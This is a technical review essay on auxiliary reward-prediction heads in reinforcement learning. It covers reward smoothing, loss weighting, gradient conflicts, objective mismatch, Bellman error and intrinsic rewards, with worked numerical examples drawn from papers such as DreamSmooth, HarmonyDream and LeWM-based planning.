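Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found in *DreamSmooth* that DreamerV3's reward head often missed sparse rewards completely. They studied four tasks. In RoboDesk, a robot arm completes three jobs in order. In Hand, a robot hand turns a block to a series of orientations. In Earthmoving, a wheel loader dumps rocks into a truck. Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements.

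The agents' mistakes matched the reward head's errors. In RoboDesk, the head didn't reliably detect the end of the second job, and the agent got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, the head didn't predict the reward for dumping rocks into the truck, and the agent often dropped them outside it.

In these tasks, the pictures just before and just after a reward can look almost the same. For example, one reward arrives when a block first touches a bin, but the camera doesn't show the exact moment of contact. Lee and colleagues argue that squared error then penalises a near miss more than no prediction at all. Suppose the only reward comes at step 3:

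| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted one step late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Split over two steps | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The late prediction is nearly perfect for choosing actions. With γ = 0.99, it gives a return of 0.970 from step 1, close to the true 0.980. The zero prediction gives a return of 0, even though its squared error is half that of the late prediction.

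The last row complicates this explanation. If a head can't distinguish a reward at step 3 from one at step 4, its best prediction is 0.5 for both. Uncertainty about timing should therefore spread the predicted reward across the possible steps, not reduce it to zero.

How these agents compress rewards may account for the difference. Like DreamerV3, they predict symlog(r) = sign(r) · ln(|r| + 1), the inverse of the symexp function that MR.Q uses to place its bins. A completed job in RoboDesk brings a reward of 300, and symlog(300) is 5.71. Suppose ten successive pictures look identical and the reward is equally likely to come at any one of them. The best prediction under squared error is then 0.571 for each picture, which symexp converts to a reward of 0.77, while the true average is 30. The reward head would therefore predict almost no reward when the pictures don't show exactly when the reward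 will come.

Absolute error is even worse because it is minimised by predicting the median, which is zero whenever the chance of a reward is below one half. Lee and colleagues also found that absolute error significantly reduced performance in RoboDesk, which fits this explanation.

### Smoothed and summed targets

Lee and colleagues' remedy, also called DreamSmooth, replaces each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

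r̃ₜ = Σ fᵢ · rₜ₊ᵢ, where the weights fᵢ add up to 1

Smoothing over three steps turns the example's targets into 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0. Predicting this pattern one step late now gives a squared error of 2/9, lower than the 3/9 from always predicting zero.

The experiments compared three kinds of reward smoothing. Uniform smoothing spreads a reward evenly over nine steps, Gaussian smoothing spreads it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three steps, and an exponential moving average spreads it only to later steps. With uniform or Gaussian smoothing, DreamerV3 learned faster and scored higher in RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, over three runs per task. Smoothing made little difference on standard control tasks and Atari games, where the rewards were already easy to predict.

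Lee and colleagues also tested other explanations in RoboDesk:

- **Rare examples.** They drew half of the training sequences from those that contained a sparse reward, much like UNREAL's balanced replay. This helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing.
- **A head that is too small.** They enlarged the reward head from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280. This had a negligible effect.
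- **The wrong loss.** They tried squared error, absolute error and two-hot classification. Reward prediction remained difficult with all three, and smoothing improved all three.

The rarity of rewards therefore seems to be part of the problem, but not all of it.

These experiments don't establish that smoothing improves features. DreamerV3's value function learns from predicted rewards, so better predictions can improve the policy even if the features stay the same. Smoothing also helped TD-MPC, which learns values from stored rewards and plans with a learned model. But DreamSmooth stores only the smoothed rewards, so it changed TD-MPC's value targets too. A cleaner test would smooth only the targets of an auxiliary head whose predictions the agent never uses, and leave the main task's rewards unchanged.

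EfficientZero, an Atari agent that plans with a learned model, predicts the discounted sum of rewards from the start of an imagined sequence up to each step, instead of the reward at each step. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, chose this target because it is easier to see that a player will miss the ball than to tell in which frame the point will be lost. If the only reward in a five-step sequence is 1 at step 3, the targets without discounting are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A prediction that is one step late is wrong only at step 3, for a squared error of 1, while predicting zero at every step gives an error of 3.

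EfficientZero's reward head receives the sequence of actions, so its target, unlike a short-term value, doesn't change with the policy. When Ye and colleagues had the agent predict each reward separately instead, scores fell, though by less than when they removed the loss for predicting the next features. EfficientZero also plans with its reward predictions, so this ablation doesn't isolate their effect on the learned features.

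### Better detection and worse play in Crafter

In Crafter, smoothing improved the detection of 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. But with Gaussian or uniform smoothing, the agents played worse than the original DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is false positives, where the head predicts a reward that never comes.

Both kinds of smoothing move part of each reward to earlier steps, so the head has to predict an achievement before the agent completes it. Lee and colleagues tested this with windows that spread rewards in only one direction. The head produced more false positives when the window moved rewards to earlier steps than when it moved them to later ones. An agent that receives a predicted reward for getting close to a goal may have less reason to reach it.

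Theory also supports moving rewards only to later steps. Lee and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for rewards smoothed in this way is also optimal for the original rewards, provided that the state includes the agent's history. The proof doesn't apply to smoothing windows that include future rewards, because the smoothed reward then depends on the policy's later actions.

The detection figures may also exaggerate the improvement. Lee and colleagues counted a reward as detected if the prediction at that exact step exceeded half the target. Without smoothing, a reward of 1 needs a prediction above 0.5. Gaussian smoothing lowers the target's peak to about 0.13, so a prediction above 0.07 counts. The measure also ignores false positives, which may be what hurt the agent.

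### An image loss that drowns out the reward

The DreamerV2 experiments left open whether reward gradients had so little effect because the image loss was much larger. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on robot-arm tasks by giving DreamerV2's reward loss more weight. The image loss on these tasks was summed over every pixel and was about 100 times as large as the reward loss.

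Ma and colleagues tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three tasks: pulling up a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering a screw. Raising the weight made the agents learn considerably faster. Removing the image loss gave poor results that varied widely between runs. So the image loss had masked useful reward gradients on these tasks, but the agents still needed it to learn well.

In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues trained agents on the same fixed set of lever-pulling data, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the result. With a reward weight of 1, the model learned that the lever rises whenever the robot's arm does, an error the image loss had hidden. In one sequence the arm failed to lift the lever, but the model predicted that the lever had moved and got the rewards wrong. With a weight of 100, it predicted both the lever's position and the rewards correctly.

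The features from the more heavily weighted model also predicted the true positions of objects more accurately. This result is better evidence for reward prediction as an auxiliary task than a higher return would be, because predicting positions tests the features directly.

A good weight for one task may be wrong for another, so HarmonyDream learns the weights. It gives each loss L its own positive number σ and minimises

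L/σ + ln σ

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives −L/σ² + 1/σ = 0, so σ = L. Every weighted loss L/σ then equals 1, whatever its original size. However, a very small loss would get an enormous weight, so Ma and colleagues replace ln σ with ln(1 + σ). The best weights are then:

| Original loss | Weight 1/σ | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
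| 0.01 | 9.5 | 0.095 |

This reduces the differences but doesn't eliminate them. Losses of 100 and 1 end up differing by a factor of only 1.6, and losses of 1 and 0.01 by a factor of about 6.5.

Over five runs per task, DreamerV2 with these weights succeeded more than 75% of the time at pushing an object to a target and more than 90% of the time at an assembly task, while the standard version learned neither task. In DreamerPro, a Dreamer agent that doesn't reconstruct pixels, the learned weights also did better on average than a hand-tuned reward weight of 1,000. The method made little difference on standard control tasks and Crafter, where the important objects are large and the background is plain. Imbalance seems to matter most when the reward depends on small objects or the image contains many distractions.

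HarmonyDream also changes the weight of the loss for predicting features, so the experiment with fixed reward weights is cleaner evidence about reward prediction. Losses of equal size also aren't necessarily equally useful. For example, while every reward is zero, the reward loss is tiny and gets a large weight, even though its targets contain no information about the task.

### Gradients that point in opposite directions

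Rebalancing doesn't help if two losses push the shared weights in opposite directions. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) propose checking the angle between the gradients. If g is the main loss's gradient for the shared weights and a is the auxiliary loss's gradient, their cosine similarity is

cos(g, a) = (g · a) / (|g| |a|)

The cosine of the angle between the main and auxiliary gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The simplest version of the method uses the auxiliary gradient only when the cosine is positive. Another version also multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine.

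For example, a network with two shared weights might have a main-task gradient of g = (3, 1). An auxiliary gradient of (1, 2) has a dot product with g of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 and a cosine of 5 / (√10 · √5) ≈ 0.71, so the method keeps it. For an auxiliary gradient of (−2, 4), the dot product is −2 and the cosine is about −0.14, so the method discards it.

That second decision may be too cautious. A small step along both gradients reduces the main loss at a rate of

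g · (g + λa) = 10 − 2λ

With λ = 1, the main loss falls at a rate of 8, compared with 10 without the side task. It starts to rise only when λ exceeds 5, so a small loss weight can make a conflict nearly harmless. The cosine alone doesn't show whether a conflict will make the main loss rise, because it ignores the gradients' lengths. An auxiliary gradient of (−20, 40) has the same cosine with the main gradient as (−2, 4), but it would make the main loss rise at λ = 1.

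Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, their weighted version still converges on the main loss, but not that it converges faster. The test also works poorly under sparse reward, because the main gradient is often close to zero before the first reward and its direction is mostly noise. The method may therefore discard the side task when it would help the encoder most. Their reinforcement-learning experiments used imitation of a teacher as the side task, so they provide no direct evidence about reward prediction.

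Lin, Baweja and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Auxiliary Task Weighting for Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the loss weights gradually instead. Their rule follows from the same calculation. A step of size α changes the main loss by roughly

−α (|g|² + Σ λᵢ g · aᵢ)

so raising λᵢ helps when g · aᵢ is positive. In the example, the weight for (1, 2) rises in proportion to 5 and the weight for (−2, 4) falls in proportion to 2. Lin and colleagues add up these products over several updates, which makes the weights less sensitive to one noisy batch.

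Their agents learned simulated robot tasks from images faster with this method than without side tasks. The side tasks included image reconstruction and next-state prediction, but not reward prediction. Both methods evaluate a side task by its effect on the main loss at the current update or a few updates later, so they could discard a side task whose features become useful only much later, such as when the agent reaches a new part of its environment.

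### Value features that memorise levels

A side task can also improve performance on a game's training levels but reduce it on new ones. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that predicting value encourages this because it can require details that the policy doesn't need.

An agent might face two corridors that look the same from the starting point except for their wallpaper. The exit is three steps to the right in the red corridor and ten steps to the right in the blue one. The agent should go right in both, but with γ = 0.9 the values are 0.81 and 0.39. A shared encoder must represent the wallpaper to predict these values. In a new corridor with green wallpaper, those features don't help the agent, and a policy that depends on them may act badly.

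Raileanu and Fergus therefore train the value function in a separate network and give the policy network an auxiliary head that predicts the advantage. For an agent that always walks right after its first step, the advantage of going right is 0 in both corridors, and the advantage of going left is −0.15 in the red one and −0.07 in the blue one. The advantages differ by at most 0.08 between the corridors, while the values differ by 0.42. Predicting the advantage thus reduces the pressure to memorise the wallpaper but doesn't remove it.

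"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" tests agents that have separate policy and value networks and whose policy network also predicts advantage. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, and then played new levels. On the new levels, they did better overall than PPO, which shared features between policy and value. They also did better than a version with separate networks whose policy network predicted value instead of advantage. This second comparison suggests that the choice of what to predict matters, as well as separating the networks.

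*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) seems to show the opposite. It also uses separate policy and value networks, but its policy network has an auxiliary value head, and its agents learned Procgen games faster than PPO agents. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the policy loss trains the policy network. In the second, the auxiliary value head's loss trains it, while a penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were before that phase.

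Both results can be true because the experiments measured different things. Cobbe and colleagues trained their agents on a practically unlimited supply of levels and measured how fast they learned. An agent that rarely sees the same level twice gains little from memorising how it looks, so value prediction has to rely on features that apply across levels. With only 200 levels, memorising is an easy way to lower the value loss. The penalty in phasic policy gradient also limits how far a value update can change the policy's current actions, but it doesn't stop the features from encoding details of particular levels.

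One could test this explanation by training phasic policy gradient with either a value head or an advantage head, on both few and many levels. A next-reward head would be a useful third condition. The next reward is 0 at the start of both corridors, so the network can predict it without using the wallpaper. Reward prediction may therefore overfit less in this way than value prediction, but neither study tested this.

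### Biases in MR.Q-style training

In MR.Q, value gradients don't reach the encoder, so the encoder can't overfit through them. Lyu and colleagues identify two other sources of bias in this kind of training. The squared-error dynamics loss doesn't ensure that features are informative, so they added another loss to their agent, DR.Q. Replay can also make the encoder overfit to the agent's earliest and worst experience.

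One experiment added 50 random numbers to each observation. This noise generally made MR.Q learn more slowly and score lower, but it affected DR.Q less. Removing DR.Q's added loss usually hurt performance, most clearly on some humanoid robots whose observations include many hand measurements that the task doesn't need.

For the second, DR.Q multiplies a stored step's usual priority, which depends on its TD error, by a factor that shrinks with age:

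max(0.1, 0.9999ⁱ)

where i is the number of newer steps in memory. The factor falls to one half after about 6,900 steps and reaches its minimum of 0.1 after about 23,000. Suppose the memory holds 500,000 steps with equal TD errors. The newest 23,000 then make up about 16% of the training samples, compared with 5% under uniform sampling. Using both TD error and age worked better than using either alone in the tests Lyu and colleagues ran.

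The two changes together helped most on the harder tasks. These are mean scores over ten runs per task for DR.Q, on scales where 1 is the maximum return for the control suite and the threshold for success on HumanoidBench:

| Benchmark | MR.Q | DR.Q |
|---|---|---|
| Control suite, 21 easier tasks | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Control suite, 7 dog and humanoid tasks | 0.723 | 0.842 |
| Control suite, 12 tasks from images | 0.395 | 0.501 |
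| HumanoidBench without hands, 14 tasks | 0.604 | 0.825 |
| HumanoidBench with hands, 14 tasks | 0.385 | 0.534 |

Part of this gap comes from DR.Q's larger encoder and higher encoder learning rate. MR.Q generally improved when given the same settings, but it still trailed DR.Q on many of the tasks tested.

Neither bias comes from the reward loss, which DR.Q keeps unchanged. The replay bias could still affect reward prediction. An agent's early experience often contains few rewards, so an encoder that overfits to it may learn mostly to predict zero. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure reward prediction separately, so their results can't confirm this.

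### A side task that helps only in some environments

Even a well-trained side task can help in one environment and hurt in another. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports this for REPPO, an agent that learns only from fresh experience. REPPO's side task is to predict the next step's features, not the reward, so it serves here only as a comparison. The value loss and the side loss train the same encoder, as in UNREAL.

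The side task was crucial for learning in some environments and made performance worse in others. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that it preserves information in the features when the reward is uninformative, but interferes when the reward already provides a good training signal. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by making the reward sparser in an otherwise unchanged environment.

The amount of data also mattered. On simulated robot tasks, removing the side task had little effect on average when each round of training used 131,072 fresh steps, but hurt more with 32,768. More data may partly replace a side task because the network then has more examples to learn the same features from through the value loss. Reward prediction could follow the same pattern, although its targets contain less information than next-step features when the reward is sparse.

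A small average effect can hide large gains and losses that cancel out. Voelcker and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to check whether the side task helps in their own application.

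## Whether a lower prediction loss means a higher reward

An agent can predict its rewards perfectly and still earn none, like the earlier agent that always walks left in the corridor with one exit. An agent that always walks right also makes every reward predictable. A third agent might walk right until it reaches E, then toss a coin to decide whether to step out or go back to D. The table gives the loss of a head that sees only the cell and predicts as well as it can, with γ = 0.9:

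| Policy | Average reward loss | Return from C |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss at E | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.81 |

The worst and the best agent have the same loss, and the coin-tossing agent has a higher loss than the one that earns nothing.

Lowering the auxiliary loss raises the return only if it makes the features more useful, the more useful features lower the policy and value losses, and lowering those two losses increases the reward. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other two hold.

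### From prediction loss to useful features

Shelhamer and colleagues expected more accurate reward prediction to go with a better policy, but their pre-training results on Atari games don't show this. The table compares how well each prediction task went on random play with the return after pre-training on that task, as a percentage of the baseline's:

| | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
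|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction, F1 score | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Return after reward pre-training | 100 | 101 | 100 | 91 | 97 | 96 |
| Dynamics task, accuracy (%) | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 90.5 | 98.6 | 70.8 |
| Return after dynamics pre-training | 99 | 105 | 101 | 102 | 61 | 37 |

The rank correlation between reward prediction's F1 score and return is about 0.06. Reward prediction failed almost completely in Seaquest without lowering the return, and it worked well in Breakout, where the return fell slightly. For the dynamics task, the rank correlation is about −0.09. Accuracy on that task was highest in BeamRider, where pre-training on it lowered the agent's return by 39%.

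Six games with three runs each can only illustrate the point. Games also differ in how predictable their rewards are and in how much room the baseline leaves for improvement, so comparing games is a weak test. A better test would be to train several encoders to different levels of accuracy in one game and compare the returns. Shelhamer and colleagues note that side tasks can produce excellent features even when accuracy on them is low, as computer-vision researchers had found.

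LeWM (LeWorldModel), a 2026 world model that learns from pictures without rewards, is a more direct example. Its training loss combines the error in predicting its own next features with a term that spreads the features out so that they can't all become identical. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted final features are closest to the goal's.

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM on scenes with two balls. A white ball bounced around on its own, while the agent had to steer a red ball to a target without hitting the white one. The distance between two scenes' features had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the change in the white ball's position, but −0.0008 with the change in the red ball's. The features hadn't collapsed, but planning failed because they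 didn't reflect the ball the agent had to move. If the encoder leaves out an object, the model doesn't have to predict anything about it, so the omission doesn't raise the prediction loss. Adding a side head that predicted information about the objects' positions made the features reflect both balls, and planning then succeeded much more often.

### From useful features to the policy and value losses

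Useful features may not lower the main loss if a head can't use them. In the maze experiments described earlier, for example, linear value functions couldn't use information that larger value functions could.

The main loss can also rise because the features have improved. Before the corridor agent finds the exit, its value estimates of 0 match every target, so the value loss is 0. If better features help it learn to reach the exit, it receives rewards that its value function doesn't yet predict, and the first TD error at E is 1. A fair comparison of two encoders would train a value head on each, using the same stored experience and the same targets. Loss curves from two agents that collect their own data don't give a fair comparison, because each agent's loss is averaged over different states.

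### What the policy loss measures

A simple policy-gradient method trains the policy with the loss

L = −average of [R · ln π(a|s)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and R is the return of that episode. An agent that always walks right takes every action with probability 1, and ln 1 = 0, so its loss is 0. So is the loss of an agent that always walks left.

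In *Spinning Up*, OpenAI explains that this loss is connected to performance for only one gradient step. When the data come from the current policy, a small step down the gradient raises the expected return on average. After that step, the data no longer come from the current policy, so further steps on the same batch can make the agent worse.

For example, an agent might choose between an action that always gives a reward of 0 and one that gives +3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of +1. It tries each action once, and the second gives −1. If p is the probability that the agent chooses the second action, the policy-gradient loss on this batch is ½ ln p. Reducing p from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the loss from −0.35 to −2.30, and the loss has no lower limit. But the expected return equals p, so it also falls from 0.5 to 0.01. OpenAI warns that driving the loss down like this usually ruins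 the policy, and advises watching only the average return.

### Bellman error and value error

The value loss looks like a better measure of progress because it compares each estimate with a target. But in TD learning, the target includes another estimate, so the Bellman error can be small when both sides of the comparison are wrong in the same direction. Three years before MR.Q, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how well it reflects the value error Δ, the difference between the estimate and the true value. The two are related by

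Bellman error = Δ(now) − γ · (average Δ at the next step)

If every value estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. If each estimate is instead off by 1 in a random direction, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1, although the value errors are a hundred times smaller. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with this γ, if the average Bellman error is 1 on the states a policy visits, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

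Missing data makes the Bellman error even less informative. Suppose a corridor agent's stored experience includes the steps from C to D and from D to E, but not the step out of E. Values of 8.1, 9 and 10 for C, D and E then give a Bellman error of 0 on the stored data, although the true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Any other multiple of the true values would also give an error of 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They took a fully trained policy, collected data from it with varying amounts of random noise in its actions, and compared two ways of learning its value function. Bellman residual minimisation lowers the Bellman error directly, by adjusting the estimates on both sides. Fitted Q-evaluation instead moves only the current estimate towards a target that it holds fixed for a while, much as agents such as DQN do. These are the results for the humanoid robot,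 with value error as a fraction of the average true value:

| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In every row, the method with the much larger Bellman error has the more accurate values. As noise increases, residual minimisation's Bellman error falls, but its value errors are about ten times as large as without noise.

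Fujimoto and colleagues did find that the Bellman error correlates strongly with the value error when the data comes from the policy itself and the value functions are trained by the same method. A falling value loss may therefore indicate more accurate values within a single run. It is less clear that the loss can be used to compare an agent with a reward head to one without, because the reward head may change how the Bellman error relates to the value error.

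Fitted Q-evaluation can make up for missing transitions only if its estimates generalise to states and actions outside the data. This generalisation depends on the features, and the method needs it early in training, when the features are still poor. A side task that improved the features early could therefore make the values more accurate without lowering the Bellman error.

An agent that acts on Q needs only the ranking of its actions, so even the value error doesn't determine the return. In the corridor, Q(C, right) is 0.81 and Q(C, left) is 0.66. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but subtracting 0.1 from the first and adding 0.1 to the second makes the agent turn the wrong way.

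### Accurate models and poor control

In model-based reinforcement learning, this problem is called objective mismatch. The name comes from Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, who measured it with PETS, an agent that learns to predict the next state and plans with those predictions. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half cheetah, a two-legged runner. They then compared each model's likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts real next states, with the reward it earned when used for planning. The correlation depended on the data used to measure likelihood:

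| Data | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The agent's own behaviour | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The low correlations in the last row are partly unsurprising, since a planner can do well with a model that is wrong about states it never visits. The correlation of 0.07 is harder to interpret because some of the half cheetah trials failed early and never recovered, which split the rewards into two groups. Still, even where the correlation was highest, many accurate models led to poor control.

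Lambert and colleagues also searched for a model with a good loss and a low reward. They started with a cartpole model that had a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and changed only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its weights. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. This proves that a model with a good loss can still lead to bad control, but not that ordinary training often produces such models.

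Part of the mismatch between prediction loss and reward came from how the loss was measured. Testing models on unbroken stretches of experience instead of randomly shuffled steps modestly strengthened the correlation between the two. This makes sense because a planner depends on a whole sequence of predictions.

Later work has often found the same weak relationship between prediction loss and return, according to a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. There is even less reason to expect the loss of an auxiliary reward head to follow the return, because no planner acts on the head's predictions.

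### Features that contain the right information

Two studies from 2026 examine agents whose features contain the information a task needs. Both use LeWM-style planning, where the agent chooses actions based on the distance between feature vectors.

A planner that minimises distance between features can choose the worse plan even when a probe reads the features perfectly. Suppose one feature is a block's position in centimetres and another is ten times the brightness of the room. One plan leaves the block 1 cm from the goal, but the brightness differs from the goal's by 1, so the feature distance is √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10. Another plan leaves the block 5 cm from the goal with the right brightness, so its distance is 5 and the planner picks it.

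Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, measured this problem on PushT, a task where a disc pushes a T-shaped block. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they ran 64 random action sequences in the simulator and compared the ranking by feature distance with the ranking by real distance from the goal. They then added two side heads to LeWM. One predicted which action led from one picture to the next, and the other predicted the action a demonstrator took on the way to a given goal. They removed both heads before testing.

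| Side heads | Rank correlation with real outcomes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Action between two pictures | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| Both | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The probe scores for state and action were nearly the same for all three models, so they would not have revealed a 43-point gap in success. The rank correlation explains only part of that gap, since adding the goal head raised success by 29 points but left the correlation almost unchanged. Among the best plans at the end of the search, the correlation was close to 0 for every model.

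These success rates come from one pass through the training data, and much of the gain seems to come from faster learning. With ten passes, the version with both heads reached 98.7%, compared with 96% for LeWM. Wang and colleagues trained only one model per configuration, so the differences could partly reflect luck in training. They also tried reward and value heads, but the targets used the wrong coordinates for PushT, so that version can't show whether reward prediction helps.

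*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) uses a side task closer to reward prediction. In the paper's tasks, success depends on whether certain quantities end up close enough to their goal values. In cube stacking, for example, the robot's hand must be within 2 cm of its goal and the cubes within 4 cm of theirs. Hara and Suzuki added linear heads that predict such quantities from both the current and the predicted features, and discarded the heads after training.

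In four manipulation tasks, at least one choice of these targets raised the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points over 2,000 trials. Predicting quantities that didn't count towards success made no significant difference. However, in a task with a coffee machine, predicting the coffee pod's position helped, while predicting the positions of both the pod and the hand didn't.

The stacking results show how a more accurate prediction can leave the agent worse off. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points:

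| Predicted quantity | All trials | Trials where only the hand must move | Trials where a cube must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | −1.30 | +5.92 | −8.24 |
| Cubes | −0.40 | −7.86 | +6.76 |
| Both | +5.05 | +9.08 | +1.18 |

With training on hand position, the error in reading it from the features fell from 3.15 cm to 0.14 cm. The planner also got better at recognising good plans. When Hara and Suzuki mixed a demonstrator's actions with 63 noisy copies, the planner ranked the original in its top five 85% of the time, up from 50%. But overall success fell slightly, because the gains in reaching didn't make up for the losses in moving cubes.

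When Hara and Suzuki used V-JEPA 2 as a frozen pretrained encoder, the error in hand position fell from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, but the success rate dropped from 29.5% to 24.4%. Neither of the two changes they tried to the distance measure restored the original success rate, and the cause is still unknown.

### Does predicting reward narrow the gap?

A loss on pictures or features counts every error by its size, whether or not it affects the task, while reward prediction counts only what affects reward. In the two-ball task, for instance, a head trained to predict rewards for reaching the target and penalties for collisions would need some information about both balls. Reward prediction should therefore reduce the mismatch between prediction loss and reward.

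Hara and Suzuki's results give this argument some support, since success improved only when the agent predicted the quantities that decide it. But their heads predicted positions at every step, which is much more informative than predicting whether the attempt has succeeded. The stacking results also show that predicting a target relevant to the task can improve one part of the task while making another worse.

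Information can also matter to the task without helping to predict the next reward. Lambert and colleagues considered training a dynamics model with more weight on higher-reward states. They argue that this would make the model more accurate near the goal but neglect the states that lead there. They didn't test this weighting, but next-reward prediction has the same weakness in the corridor.

Predicting several rewards in a row helps with this, but longer predictions tend to be less accurate. If a model has a 99% chance of being right at each step, it gets all 25 steps of a plan right only about 78% of the time. This is one reason the DeepMDP bound on value error includes the error in predicted features as well as the reward error.

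The data distribution can also cause a mismatch between prediction loss and reward. Suppose that once in 1,000 steps an agent chooses between two doors of different colours, and only one hides a reward of 1. If the features don't distinguish the colours, the best prediction for either door is 0.5. The average squared error is then only 0.00025, but the agent opens the wrong door half the time. Balanced sampling would give this error more weight, but only after the agent has found the reward often enough to store some examples.

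No sampling scheme can correct for states that the agent has never reached. Suppose the agent also gets a reward of 0.1 for stepping out of the corridor past A, and it finds that exit before the other. It learns to walk left and gets a return of 0.081 instead of 0.81. It predicts every reward it receives perfectly, so its reward loss doesn't show that a larger reward exists.

The gap matters more if the task later changes. Lambert and colleagues took cartpole models trained to keep the cart near the centre and used them to plan moves to other positions. Performance dropped for more distant goals, where the agent had little data. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model that fits only the states the policy visits is often good enough in a single fixed task, but that fixing the mismatch becomes critical when the environment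 changes. The same probably applies to features trained to predict reward.

### Using the prediction loss as a reward

Designers can also add a prediction loss to the agent's reward. This bonus is called an intrinsic reward because it comes from the agent itself. Shelhamer and colleagues suggested doing this with the losses from their side tasks, so that the agent would seek out transitions it couldn't yet predict, learn them and then move on.

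When the loss is used to shape features, gradient descent changes the encoder to make the loss smaller, whereas an intrinsic reward based on the loss trains the policy to visit states where it is large. With the intrinsic reward, prediction error affects behaviour directly, and a high loss can be a sign that exploration is working.

*Intrinsically Motivated Self-supervised Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2021) adds this kind of bonus to agents that already have a self-supervised side task. It reports faster learning and better generalisation on simulated robot tasks, especially with sparse reward. Since the agents had the side task with or without the bonus, the improvement is better evidence that changing what the agent explores helps than that the side task improves its features.

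Reward prediction error would make a poor exploration bonus before the agent receives its first reward. A corridor agent that has seen only zero rewards predicts zero everywhere, including in cells it hasn't visited. Its prediction is correct until it steps out past E, so the bonus gives it no reason to go there. The error in predicting the next picture would be more useful, because it is usually larger in unfamiliar cells.

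A bonus can also distract the agent from its task. Suppose a light in the corridor switches on or off at random at every step, and the agent earns β times its loss in predicting the light. Its average loss can't fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per step. With γ = 0.9, watching forever is worth 6.9β, which exceeds the 0.81 for walking to the exit if β is above about 0.12. Shelhamer and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be crucial to reward learning progress (a fall in the loss) instead of the loss itself. Once the agent has learned that the light is random, its progress stops and the bonus disappears. A prediction head that only shapes features can waste capacity on the light, but it gives the agent no incentive to keep watching.

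### Measuring return instead

The most reliable way to judge a side task is to repeat an ablation over several independent training runs, rather than test one trained agent many times. Hara and Suzuki tested both models on the same 2,000 trials, which removes differences in difficulty and allows a statistical test to detect a gap as small as 0.3 percentage points. But when they trained five versions of the stacking model that predicted both quantities, with different loss weights and random seeds, the gains ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 points. A small gap between two trained models can therefore be statistically significant and still be weak evidence about the method.

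Both agents should also get the same amount of tuning, stored experience and updates. One control is to put a stop-gradient in front of the reward head, as in the Dreamer experiments. Another is to shuffle the reward targets among the training samples. The encoder still receives extra gradients, but the targets no longer contain information about which states bring reward. If the agent with shuffled targets improves as much as the one with real targets, the improvement probably doesn't come from reward information.

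The side loss is still worth recording to check that the head works. Without balanced sampling, however, the loss can be very low even if the head has learned only how rare rewards are. Researchers can detect this by comparing the head with a constant prediction on the same held-out data, and by reporting its errors separately for steps with and without a reward.
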